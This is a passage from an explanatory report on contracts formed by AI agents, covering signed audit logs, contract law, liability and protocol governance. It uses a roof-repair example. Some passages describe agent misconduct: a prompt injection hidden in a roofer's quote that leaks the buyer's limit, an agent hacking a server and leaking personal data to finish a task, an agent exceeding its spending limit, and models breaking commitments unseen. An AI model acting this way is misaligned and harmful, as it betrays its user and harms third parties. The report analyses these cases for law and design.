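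InterSAGE, by Zou and colleagues, logs every tool use, message, delegation and payment with a time, a result and the hash of the previous entry. The signing key sits in an isolated component that the agent can't read, so an attacker who takes over the agent can't forge the record of its past actions. The attacker could still use the agent's real permissions to make a bad deal, and InterSAGE would log it. The design also assumes that the isolated component and the central registry of agents can be trusted.

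Talea, the system in the design study by Eberhardt and Habiba, connects the records of several organisations. It runs on the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky, where each account publishes signed records. An acceptance cites the address and hash of the exact offer, and a revised offer is a new record. The seller must then either confirm the deal or close it, but not both. If the homeowner's agent accepts and hears nothing, it has to keep the $4,700 set aside, because the roofer may have sent a confirmation that hasn't arrived yet.

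None of the four has handled a real commercial deal in the tests their designers describe.

| Design | What the designers tested | What they left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Stone: ATXN | No tests reported | Whether software can reliably check an agent's limits |
| Kadaboina: Anumati | A check of nine properties in a small formal model; 35 unit tests; a demonstration with two agents | Signature checks, which the code lacks; dishonest agents |
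| Zou and colleagues: InterSAGE | Security arguments on paper | Speed and deployment |
| Eberhardt and Habiba: Talea | A sandbox for conversations; a formal model of two deals; 864 checks on outgoing messages | The commercial controls, which are only specified; any benefit over ordinary signed messages |

In Kadaboina's demonstration, an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed to a data company's terms, which prohibited combining customers' data to profile their behaviour. The system blocked a request made for that purpose and allowed one for statistical analysis. Each check took well under a millisecond. But Kadaboina warns that a language model may interpret the same clause differently on two runs, and recommends a more predictable way to interpret clauses in real use.

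In Eberhardt and Habiba's formal model, no reachable state violated the rules, including all 576 in the largest version. Removing the budget check let the buyer overspend, and releasing the buyer's money when a deadline passed left a confirmed deal unfunded. These results support the rules about reserving money, but Eberhardt and Habiba acknowledge that the same rules would work without a shared record.

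Stone acknowledges that ATXN's weakest point is its assumption that software can check whether an agent stayed within its limits. Nine of the ten agents on a panel Stone consulted assumed this, and none demonstrated it. In the running-shoe example, the limits are only advisory, so the system would log a breach without stopping it.

### What an intact record leaves out

A record can pass every check and still contain a false statement. If a roofer signs "roof repaired" while the roof still leaks, the log will keep the false statement intact. The record still has some value, because the roofer can't later deny having signed it.

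The record also doesn't show why an agent agreed. Anumati stores a reason for each decision, but the agent writes that reason itself, in free text, and nobody can confirm that it describes what led to the decision. The agent also records its own understanding of each clause. Kadaboina admits that a malicious agent could record that it understood a prohibition and then ignore it, but argues that the record would at least make bad faith easier to prove. Reviewers can miss a broken commitment even when the agent is honest. Experiments by Shi and colleagues showed that a model can break its word without its written reasoning showing any awareness of it, so a reviewer who read that reasoning would find nothing wrong.

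The log also misses agreements that nobody recorded. If the roofer phones the homeowner and they agree that mid-July will do, the log's hashes will still verify. Two agents could also settle something through a channel that neither of them logs. Comparing the log with outside evidence can expose some of these omissions. For example, a bank payment of $5,200 against a recorded price of $4,700 would prompt questions.

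The record can't show whether $4,700 was a good price. To judge that, a reviewer would have to compare it with other people's roofing deals.

### Showing a reviewer part of a deal

That brings audit into conflict with confidentiality, as Eberhardt and Habiba found in their airline example. The airline needs 300 rooms and has a budget of 200,000 dirhams. It books 120 rooms from one hotel for 72,000, 100 from a second for 58,000, and 80 from a third for 52,000. No hotel may see another's offer or learn how many rooms the airline still needs, because a hotel that knew the airline was 80 rooms short late in the evening could raise its price. Each hotel sees only its own exchange, as it would with ordinary private messages. Only the airline can connect the three deals, through a signed record that it keeps to itself.

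If the homeowner's agent had asked three roofers for quotes, only the homeowner's side could show why it chose this one. A losing roofer who suspected that the agent just took the first reply would have no way to check. Publishing everything would let the roofer check, but it would create a worse problem, because other people on the AT Protocol may copy a record before its author deletes it.

Publishing only a hash is safer, but a price is easy to recover from its plain hash. A computer can hash all 601 whole-dollar prices from $4,400 to $5,000 almost instantly and see which one matches. Adding a long random number, called a salt, to the price before hashing prevents this.

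Salts also allow selective disclosure, which means proving some facts from a signed record without revealing the rest. The agents' software hashes each term of the roof deal (the price, the date, the bond and the address) with its own salt, and both sides sign the list of hashes. When the roofer disputes the deadline, the homeowner gives the reviewer the date, the bond and the salts for those two terms. The reviewer hashes each term with its salt and finds the results in the signed list. The price and the address stay hidden, but neither side can change them later.

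The signed list looks the same each time it is shown, so an insurer and a tax inspector who compared their copies could tell they had seen the same deal. Some newer signature schemes avoid this by producing a fresh proof for each reviewer. Stone recommends using one of them, BBS+, to show, without handing over a principal's identity documents, that the principal is legally able to make a contract.

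Selective disclosure also lets people leave out terms that hurt them. A roofer could reveal the price and hide a clause that allows extra time in wet weather, or a homeowner could do the reverse. The two sides should therefore agree in advance which terms a reviewer always sees. Eberhardt and Habiba's warning about counter-offers also applies, because hiding a figure in the record doesn't help if the agent's bargaining has already revealed it.

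The same method could help auditors find faults that don't show up in any single deal, such as an agent that regularly concedes too early. A marketplace could give an auditor the price, the roof's size and material, and the model behind each agent for 1,000 repairs, while withholding names and addresses. In a small town, though, the roof's size and the date of the work might be enough to identify the house.

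## When an agent's promise binds a person, and how it can be undone

An intact record can show that two agents agreed on $4,700, 30 June and a $1,000 bond, but not whether the homeowner owes the money. That depends on contract law, which began dealing with unsupervised software long before agents could bargain.

### Contracts that no person has read

In the United States the main text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model statute that each state can enact. Under section 14, the software of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what it did. One example in the act's commentary is a carmaker's computer that orders parts from a supplier's computer, which confirms the order and processes the shipment. A contract normally requires intention on both sides. According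 to the commentary, that intention comes from how people program and use the machine, so a homeowner whose software agreed to a roofing contract can't escape it by proving that nobody read it.

The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted UETA, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, for example, repeats UETA's rule on contracts formed by two electronic agents word for word. New York has its own electronic-signature law, and the federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts that electronic agents form.

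UETA removes only the objection that no human took part. The parties must still have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from the circumstances, and ordinary contract law still determines the terms. So although a contract may well exist, a court could still ask whether a particular clause, such as a raised cancellation fee, became part of it. This qualifies Kadaboina's warning that section 14 leaves people bound to terms their agents never evaluated. Section 8 adds a small protection by barring a roofer from enforcing terms against a homeowner if the roofer's system stopped the homeowner's side from saving or printing them.

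The Model Law on Automated Contracting offers similar rules to every country. UNCITRAL, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, adopted it in July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. Under article 5, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed what the software did. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute the software's actions, for example by accepting a marketplace's rules. Otherwise the actions are attributed to the person who used the system to carry them out, even if the result surprised them. UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) lists factors that help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the roof deal, most of these point to the homeowner.

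It is unclear whether any country has enacted the Model Law. UNCITRAL's table of countries that have adopted its texts had no column for it as of 1 September 2026 (UNCITRAL, 2026). UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce has spread to more than 100 jurisdictions, according to *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* on the Canadian legal site Slaw. The Commonwealth's 2025 template, described in an article in the Cambridge International Law Journal, also covers automated contracting and could bring the newer rules into national laws.

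In May 2025 the European Law Institute, a non-profit that proposes legal reforms, published rules for consumers' agents, which it calls digital assistants. The rules bind nobody unless a legislature enacts them or parties write them into a contract. The institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises the main provisions. Article 6 requires suppliers to build in a step where the consumer confirms a contract or can object to it, or to let consumers opt out entirely. Article 22 limits the consumer's responsibility when the assistant departs from what a consumer could reasonably expect.

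### The same roof at $4,700, $5,600 and $4,990

The $4,700 deal is within the homeowner's limit, so it binds the homeowner under all three texts, even if a cousin offers to fix the roof for free the next day.

Suppose the agent ignores the $5,000 limit and accepts $5,600. If a human broker had done this, the homeowner would normally owe nothing unless they had led the roofer to believe the broker had that authority (known as apparent authority) or accepted the deal afterwards. But UETA's commentary treats software as a tool, and generally holds whoever uses a tool responsible for the results. A homeowner could therefore be worse off when a program exceeds its limit than when a broker does. Courts might soften this, because section 9 makes the effect of an agent's message depend on the surrounding circumstances. The drafters also foresaw that software might one day learn and act autonomously,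 and left courts room to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly.

Under article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law, an optional provision, the roofer can't rely on an action by the homeowner's agent if the homeowner could not reasonably have expected it and the roofer knew, or should have known, that the homeowner did not expect it. The $5,600 deal probably doesn't meet the second condition, because under AP2 the roofer can't see the $5,000 ceiling. Hiding the ceiling helps the homeowner bargain but weakens this defence.

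The European Law Institute's article 22 would probably protect the homeowner here, since anyone who sets a limit expects the assistant to respect it. The loss then falls on the roofer, who may already have bought slate. At the webinar, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised this concern about fairness to traders. A roofer can reduce the risk by waiting for AP2's payment receipt before ordering slate, and would then learn that $5,600 is too much without learning the limit. A roofer who went ahead after a receipt showing an error would find it hard to claim ignorance.

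In the third deal, the roofer learns the homeowner's limit through a prompt injection hidden in the quote, and then charges $4,990, which is within the mandate. Ordinary contract law lets a victim of fraud cancel, though a court would have to decide whether hidden instructions to a program amount to deceiving the person who uses it. Article 8 is less certain to help the homeowner. The roofer obviously knew what was going on, but UNCITRAL's drafters described an unexpected action as one that leads to a contract the party would have refused, or accepted only on fundamentally different terms. A homeowner who authorised $5,000 would struggle to argue that a price of $4,990 fits that description.

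| Deal | UETA and ordinary contract law | UNCITRAL's law with article 8 | European Law Institute's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,700, within the limit | Binds the homeowner | Binds the homeowner | Binds the homeowner |
| $5,600, above a limit the roofer can't see | Probably binds the homeowner | Probably binds the homeowner | Probably does not bind the homeowner |
| $4,990, after the roofer manipulates the agent | The homeowner has a good case for cancelling, if the record shows the hidden text | Uncertain, because the price is one the homeowner authorised | Uncertain, because it depends on whether people can expect an agent to resist such text |

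If an outsider plants the false information and the roofer knows nothing about it, the homeowner's position is much weaker under the first two columns. UNCITRAL's guide counts third-party interference as a possible cause of an unexpected action, but article 8 still protects a roofer who had no reason to suspect anything.

### When the mistake is a machine's

Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with another person's electronic agent, if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it, such as a confirmation screen. The individual must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what they received, and not have benefited from what they received. The drafters had in mind a person using a website.

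A homeowner who types "10 roof vents" instead of "1" into a roofer's website may have the right to undo the order, but not if the homeowner's own agent makes the mistake. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws calls an agent's mistake a system error and excludes it from this rule. A homeowner who gives their own agent the wrong instruction isn't covered either, because the rule's wording applies only to mistakes made in dealing with someone else's agent. The right is also lost once the roofer has finished the work, because the homeowner has then benefited from it.

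Another part of section 10 does apply between two machines. If the parties agree on a security procedure for detecting changes or errors, and only one side follows it, that side can cancel if the other would have caught the problem by following it too. Suppose both agents agree to check a hash of every acceptance, a transmission fault turns $4,700 into $7,400, and the roofer's system skips the check. The homeowner can cancel the $7,400 acceptance. This gives marketplaces a legal reason to require such checks, but the rule covers only errors that the procedure would detect. If an agent misreads a photograph, the hash will still match, because the agent sent exactly the message it generated.

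UETA leaves everything else to the law of mistake, and the parties can't contract out of that rule. In the United States, someone who made a serious mistake about a basic assumption of the contract can sometimes cancel it, particularly if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. If the agents agree to repair the north side of the roof and the roofer climbs up and sees that the leak is on the south, the roofer has reason to know of the mistake. The law can also help the roofer if the roofer's agent drops a zero and quotes $470, because the homeowner should realise that something is wrong.

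Deciding what anyone "knows" is harder when only machines read the messages. Singapore's courts faced this question in *Quoine v B2C2*, in which a glitch led a trading algorithm to make cryptocurrency deals at 250 times the market rate. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a column by a senior technologist at Singapore's government technology agency, explains that the court looked at what the programmer had intended. The exchange had reversed the trades, and the court held that it had no right to.

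That approach suited an algorithm that did exactly what its programmer wrote, but no programmer wrote a rule about the price of this roof. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a provision that would have inferred a person's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances of its use. They dropped it because legal requirements vary so much, and left the matter to judges. So if the roofer's agent notes in its log that the homeowner's offer looks like a mistake, then accepts it while the roofer is asleep, a court might or might not treat the roofer as having known about the mistake. If it did, companies would have a reason to keep less detailed logs, which would make honest mistakes harder to prove.

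### What courts and tribunals have decided

The best-known case about a company's responsibility for its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. When Air Canada refused the discount, he took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own words. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and ordered the airline to pay.

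A roofer whose agent promises a ten-year guarantee that the roofer doesn't offer could expect a similar ruling. But the tribunal was deciding whether the airline had carelessly given a customer false information, not whether a chatbot had formed a contract, and small-claims decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot had also only answered a question, while the agents in the roof deal closed a sale. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's analysis, nevertheless expects US courts to reach the same result.

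The newer American cases in that analysis mostly concern harm to people rather than disputed deals. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product-liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that a company selling AI hiring tools can be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent. Both rulings came early in the cases, and neither decided whether the company was liable.

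Two lawsuits against OpenAI were also pending in November 2026. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Florida's attorney general sued both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. A win for either plaintiff might make developers more careful, but neither case would settle whether an agent's agreement to a $5,600 roof repair binds the homeowner.

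### Who pays when the agent is at fault

Even if the homeowner owes the roofer, the company behind the homeowner's agent may be liable to the homeowner. UNCITRAL's Model Law does not affect such claims. It determines who is liable to the other party to a deal, not who finally bears the loss.

The agent provider's terms of service are usually the first to address who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest agent developers, which it does not name, has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. If a roofer's agent runs on such a service and mistakenly promises to replace a whole roof for $4,700, the roofer would bear the cost. Those terms apply to business customers, so a homeowner on a consumer plan may face different ones. Consumer law may also limit how much responsibility a company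 can shift to a household.

Large customers may be able to negotiate their contracts with agent providers. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) advises companies to confirm that an agent's unauthorised transaction counts as a breach by the provider, and to ask for spending caps and the ability to reverse actions. A small business, such as a roofer with four employees, will probably have to accept the provider's standard terms.

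The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* would put more duties on suppliers. Articles 12 and 15 cover conflicts of interest and require a supplier to warn users when it learns of a problematic trader. The conflict-of-interest rule would matter if the company behind the homeowner's agent took commission from certain roofers. The document also covers suppliers' liability to outsiders and scales businesses' duties to their size. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official at the webinar, welcomed the legal certainty but cautioned that some provisions may be rigid enough to hold back innovation.

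Outsiders are the hardest group to protect. In May 2026, a working group convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a discussion paper on liability for agents. In one of its examples, as The Business Times recounts, a user tells her agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server holding her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it, gets the data and leaks other people's personal information. Its reasoning shows that it would normally have asked her first, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

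Different companies may have built the model behind such an agent, supplied its tools, platform or cloud servers, and deployed it. A victim suing for negligence has to show that a particular company owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the loss. The company that trained the model may never have heard of the one whose server the agent attacked. Working out whether the cause was the user's instruction, a missing safeguard or the model's training could require logs and code that the victim can't get. Contracts among the companies can settle who reimburses whom, but the people whose data leaked aren't parties to those contracts.

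Lawmakers could instead make certain companies pay whether or not they were careless. Companies would still have a reason to test their agents, because careful companies would cause fewer accidents and pay less often. If $20,000 of testing cut a company's harmful errors from ten a year to two, at $5,000 each, it would save $40,000 a year in payouts. The column therefore overstates the problem when it objects that companies would lose the incentive to test because they would face the same liability whether or not they tested thoroughly. The more serious difficulty is choosing which company in the chain should pay.

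In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October 2026. According to Dickinson Wright, it could expose both the developers of agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something. Because the bill targets hacking, it would do little for someone whose agent overpaid for a roof. Product-liability law usually would not help either, since it generally covers injury and property damage, not a bad price.

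### Agreeing in advance where a dispute goes

If the homeowner and the roofer have a dispute, they first need to know which terms apply, which state's law governs them and who will hear the case. A2A has no standard field for any of these. In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association, which runs private alternatives to court hearings, introduced its Legal Context Protocol to attach all three to an agent's transaction. The roof deal could then refer to the marketplace's May terms, the law of the homeowner's state and a named forum, and each agent could check them before accepting.

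This would spare the parties a preliminary dispute over the forum, but it would not make the choice of forum fair. If the roofer's agent fills in those details and the homeowner's agent accepts any valid terms, the homeowner may have given up the right to go to court without knowing it. The Association also earns fees from the cases it handles, so it has an interest in becoming the default. A homeowner should be able to set limits on these terms in the mandate, for example by refusing any forum outside their own state.

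Standard clauses may also help. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted terms for businesses, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which the European Law Institute (ELI) had not approved as of the May 2026 version. The wider project with UNCITRAL, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, also covers consumers and runs until March 2027.

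### Getting out of the deal

A homeowner who wants to undo the roof deal has four main options:

| Remedy | What the homeowner must show | What it can achieve | Main difficulty with the roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation window | That the window covers this deal and is still open | Ends the deal without a reason | Urgent repairs and online deals may fall outside it |
| Rescission, which cancels the contract and returns both sides to where they started | Fraud, or a mistake that the law recognises | Cancels the price and the work | Nobody can hand back a repaired roof |
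| Arbitration | A breach, or a reason the contract is invalid | A binding decision, with compensation or cancellation | Fees may exceed the loss |
| Claim against the agent's provider | A fault that caused the loss | Compensation, with the roof deal left in place | The provider's terms, and access to its logs |

Cancellation windows are the simplest remedy because nobody has to prove fault. European Union law generally gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from a contract made at a distance, but not when the consumer asked the trader to visit for an urgent repair. The US federal three-day rule mainly covers door-to-door sales and excludes sales made entirely online. An urgent roof repair arranged online by two agents could therefore fall outside both rules, though state law or the marketplace may offer more protection.

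Rescission works best before the roofer starts. After that, a court would have to value the work. If the homeowner cancelled the $4,990 deal for fraud and a court valued the repair at $4,500, the homeowner might recover $490. Recovery is easier if the money is still in escrow, since the homeowner doesn't have to get a refund from the roofer. The roofer's bond helps only if its terms cover this kind of dispute.

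All four remedies are weak in the same way, because they depend on people noticing and reacting while the agents carry on. The failures Reid and colleagues study include oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene. Suppose the agents close the roof deal at 2:00 in the morning. By 2:01 the roofer's agent has ordered $1,800 of slate cut to size, and by 2:02 it has hired a scaffolder. At 8:00 the homeowner reads that the repair is for the wrong side. A lawyer might get the contract cancelled months later, but by then somebody will have paid for the slate. Deadlines can also pass before anyone knows about them. Under section 15 of UETA, a message counts as received once it reaches the system the recipient uses for such messages, even if no person knows about it. If a two-day period for objecting started on receipt, it could begin and end while the homeowner was away for the weekend.

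The objection is weaker for a roof than for a cryptocurrency trade, because the deal can include a delay. The agents could agree that the contract takes effect at 6:00 the next evening unless either human objects, much like the objection model in the European Law Institute's article 6. The slate order would have to wait until then, which is a drawback if rain is coming.

Some markets also reverse transactions at closer to machine speed. UNCITRAL's guide cites algorithmic trading platforms whose rules undo erroneous trades, and article 8 preserves such agreements. *Quoine* shows why the rule has to exist before the error occurs. A home-repair marketplace could adopt a rule that cancels any deal above a signed limit within an hour and releases the money automatically. The rule would catch the $5,600 deal, because a program can compare the price with the limit. It would miss the $4,990 deal,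 and an arbitrator, however fast, would miss it too unless someone discovered that the agent had disclosed its limit.

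## Who writes the rules that agents follow

A marketplace rule that cancels any deal above a signed limit would protect the homeowner, but whoever writes it could also decide how agents settle on a price. The homeowner will pay up to $5,000 and the roofer will accept as little as $4,400, but neither person's instructions determine how to divide the $600 difference.

### A rule worth $600

Suppose the rules let the roofer's agent make one final offer, which the homeowner's agent can only accept or refuse. If the roofer's agent knew the homeowner's limit, it would ask for $5,000, and the homeowner's agent would accept, since its instructions allow that price. If the homeowner's agent made the final offer instead and knew the roofer's minimum, it would offer $4,400.

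| Rule | Price | Homeowner pays below the limit by | Roofer earns above the minimum by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roofer's agent makes the final offer | $5,000 | $0 | $600 |
| The agents split the difference | $4,700 | $300 | $300 |
| Homeowner's agent makes the final offer | $4,400 | $600 | $0 |

The first and last rows are extremes. An agent that had to guess the other side's limit would probably be less greedy, because a wrong guess loses the deal.

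Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the IT company Cognizant, has built the equal split into a program. In *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), he describes a demonstration where agents search and talk, but ordinary code, called the arbiter, sets every binding price. The language models can't choose the numbers the arbiter uses, because Hodjat thinks they are often too kind and would give money away.

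The arbiter first works out U, the lower of the buyer's ceiling and the seller's catalogue price. If the seller's floor, S, is higher than U, there is no deal. Otherwise the arbiter picks the price p that makes

(U − p) × (p − S)

as large as possible. The first factor is the buyer's gain and the second is the seller's. They always add up to U − S, and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, so the answer is the midpoint, (U + S)/2. Economists call this the Nash bargaining solution with equal bargaining power. In Hodjat's example, a travel package with a catalogue price of $1,050, a floor of $910 and a buyer's ceiling of $1,000 sells for $955.

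The arbiter sets the price of the roof repair at $4,700 if the roofer doesn't advertise a price. If the roofer's website lists the repair at $4,800, U falls to $4,800 and the price to $4,600, so the catalogue rule saves the homeowner $100. The equal split is also a choice. The general formula is S + w × (U − S), where w is the seller's share. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.55 would add $30 to the price, which few homeowners would notice.

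A published rule also lets each side work out the other's private limit. When the agents bargained freely, neither side could tell that $4,700 was the midpoint. A homeowner who knows the rule can calculate that the roofer's floor was 2 × $4,700 − $5,000 = $4,400, and remember it for next time. Hodjat acknowledges that prices can reveal limits, and that people may gain by misreporting their limits. A roofer who claims a floor of $4,800 gets $4,900 from this homeowner, but gets no deal with one whose limit is $4,700. The formula also ignores timing, quality and cancellation terms. Hodjat expects that such arbiters would have to come from outside companies that both sides trust, and warns that they could become a chokepoint.

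### Developers' bargaining norms

Without an arbiter, the price depends on how the agents behave, which their developers shape in training. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, says Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. It also rules out white lies but allows Claude to withhold information. A Claude agent can therefore refuse to reveal the homeowner's $5,000 limit, but it shouldn't claim that the homeowner can pay only $4,500.

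That is stricter than the usual standard for American lawyers. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid false statements of material fact, but under their commentary a claim about what a client would settle for ordinarily doesn't count as one. If the roofer's agent runs on a model with the lawyers' standard, it can bluff about the lowest price the roofer would accept, and the homeowner's agent can't bluff in return. How much that costs the homeowner depends on whether agents believe such claims.

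In autumn 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking, reported that the company was consulting law firms on "negotiating norms" for its agents. According to NDTV Profit's account of the report, Anthropic wants to understand how lawyers represent a client while honouring fair outcomes. It is also considering how often an agent should check with its user, and how an agent should judge another AI system's reliability without becoming ever more suspicious. One idea is a digitally signed document containing the user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow, much like an AP2 mandate. The company declined to comment.

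In the United States, state courts adopt the rules for lawyers and can take away a lawyer's licence, whereas Anthropic writes Claude's norms itself and can change them with the next model. A law firm also generally can't act for both sides of the same deal, but Claude could bargain for both the homeowner and the roofer, as it did for buyers and sellers in Project Deal. A norm about fair outcomes would then set the price almost as directly as Hodjat's formula.

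Project Swap, Anthropic's book-trading experiment, offers some evidence on how a considerate norm affects the person represented. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half also had to make sure everyone went home with a book. According to figures in Clubic, a French technology site, the more cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. Yet the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher on how well the books matched people's preferences, while agents running on Opus scored 0.12 points higher than those on Haiku. So consideration made little difference to the match in a book swap among colleagues, where two people can each prefer the other's book. It could hurt the person represented more in the roof deal, where every dollar the homeowner's agent concedes goes to the roofer.

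### Who has a vote on the protocols

Protocols affect the deal less directly, by fixing what agents can put in a standard form. A2A has no field for a deadline because the people who decide its contents haven't added one. The voting rules for A2A and two shopping protocols were as follows in spring 2026:

| Protocol | Who votes | How a decision passes |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | One representative each from Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow | Majority of those present, with at least half the members attending |
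| Universal Commerce Protocol | Four members from Google, four from Shopify and four elected from any organisation | Majority |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe, as "Founding Maintainers" | The two companies govern jointly; major changes need a formal proposal |

A2A's governance file sets the quorum at four members, so three companies can settle most questions when only four attend a meeting. An electronic vote needs five. All eight companies on the committee sell software, cloud services or network equipment. Nobody on the committee represents the people whose agents use the protocol, or small businesses such as the roofer.

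Anyone can contribute to the A2A project, which intends its meetings to be open to the public. For example, a roofing trade body could write an extension with fields for bonds and completion dates, then ask the committee to make it official. Under A2A's *Extension and Binding Governance*, the trade body would have to show community interest or adoption and commit people to maintaining the extension. A majority of the committee members at the meeting would also have to approve it, and the trade body would have no vote.

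The committee's membership may soon change, because the eight companies' right to appoint members lasts only for a "startup phase". The file requires the committee to choose a longer-term arrangement, such as elections, to start 18 months after the project began. Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, so the change is due in December 2026 unless the committee has picked another date.

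A2A's move to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026 did not merge it with the Model Context Protocol. The two keep separate steering committees, according to Forkast. The foundation's own board deals with strategy, policy and which new projects to accept, and its seats depend on membership dues. The Agentic AI Foundation charges these amounts to an organisation that isn't yet a Linux Foundation member:

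| Level | Dues | Place on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum, limited to eight members | $370,000 | A guaranteed seat each |
| Gold | $220,000 | Can nominate candidates for a shared, elected seat |
| Silver | $10,000 to $95,000, depending on headcount | None guaranteed |
| Associate, for approved non-profits, universities and governments | Free | No seat and no vote |

The foundation has no Platinum places left. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that it has grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250 since December 2025, but there are still only eight guaranteed seats. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026), by David Nalley, who chairs the board and works for Amazon Web Services, reports that the Platinum members also supply the entire Technical Committee, which reviews new projects. Anyone can watch the committee's meetings or their recordings,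 and members at every level can join the working groups, including one on agentic commerce.

A non-profit consumer group could join free as an Associate member if the foundation approved it, which is probably the closest the homeowner could come to being represented there. The group could argue for a rule that makes agents disclose their model, and could propose a working group on the subject, but it couldn't vote.

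The Universal Commerce Protocol gives its founders more control. Google and Shopify hold eight of the twelve votes on its Tech Council, enough to pass anything together. The other four seats come up for election every six months. Versions of the rules differ on whether the founding members or the whole council elects them, but the founders' eight votes are enough to fill the seats either way. On 24 April 2026, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair on the council (Universal Commerce Protocol, 2026). Eight companies besides the founders don't fit into four elected seats, so the voting rules have presumably changed or will have to. Sellers have some presence on this council through the retailers and shopping platforms. Working groups can also define features for their own field and submit them to the council, which is another possible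 route for the roofers.

OpenAI and Stripe run the Agentic Commerce Protocol for now, with a promised path towards broader community governance. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* also credits Meta with helping to build it. More than 60 payment and finance organisations support AP2, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*. Announcements tend to give only the number of supporters, which doesn't show how many have a vote on what goes into a protocol.

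### Standards bodies that anyone can join

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's core standards, has no members and holds no formal votes. Anyone can join a mailing list or post a draft, as Sharma did with PACT and Stone with ATXN. The chairs of a working group judge whether there is "rough consensus", meaning that the group has dealt with every serious objection even if some people still disagree. The roofers' trade body would formally have the same standing as Google, but large companies can pay engineers to follow a draft for the years it often takes to become a standard, and a trade body probably can't.

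The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has a community group on agent protocols. The group invites people to online meetings every two weeks and offers to move some of them to suit other time zones (W3C, *Meetings & Communication*, 2025). Joining is free, but the specifications that community groups write are not official W3C standards.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. The initiative supports voluntary standards that industry develops, so it gives the public sector some influence but not control.

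### Terms that platforms set for agents

A marketplace can simply announce its terms. Some shopping sites already instruct visiting agents to read the conditions of sale and follow them through to the purchase, according to *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), an opinion on AI agents by France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence. According to the same opinion, sellers must apply to join the Agentic Commerce Protocol and then submit their catalogue regularly, while under the Universal Commerce Protocol they list their services and payment methods in a file on their own website. A roofer whose application was rejected under the first protocol would be invisible to the agents that rely on it.

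Platforms can also block the buyer's agent. Amazon has sued Perplexity, an AI search company, alleging that Perplexity's agent entered customers' accounts and disguised automated activity as a person browsing. If Amazon's position prevails, a customer's permission may not be enough to let an agent use their account when the platform objects.

Meta went further in October 2025, when it introduced terms that barred companies from WhatsApp's business messaging service if their main product was an AI assistant. Businesses could still use AI for side functions such as customer support. The roofer's agent could therefore probably have answered enquiries on WhatsApp, but a general assistant working for the homeowner could not have operated there. Meta argued that general chatbots fell outside the purpose of the service and would take substantial resources to support. On 24 December 2025, about three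 weeks before the terms were to take full effect, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend them. The European Commission imposed its own interim measures in June 2026.

### The French regulator's opinion

The Autorité de la concurrence opened its inquiry in January 2026 on its own initiative. It ran a public consultation from 29 January to 6 March, received responses from about forty organisations, interviewed companies and other regulators, and published the opinion on 17 July. In an opinion like this, the authority describes a sector, identifies risks and makes recommendations, but doesn't decide whether any company broke the law.

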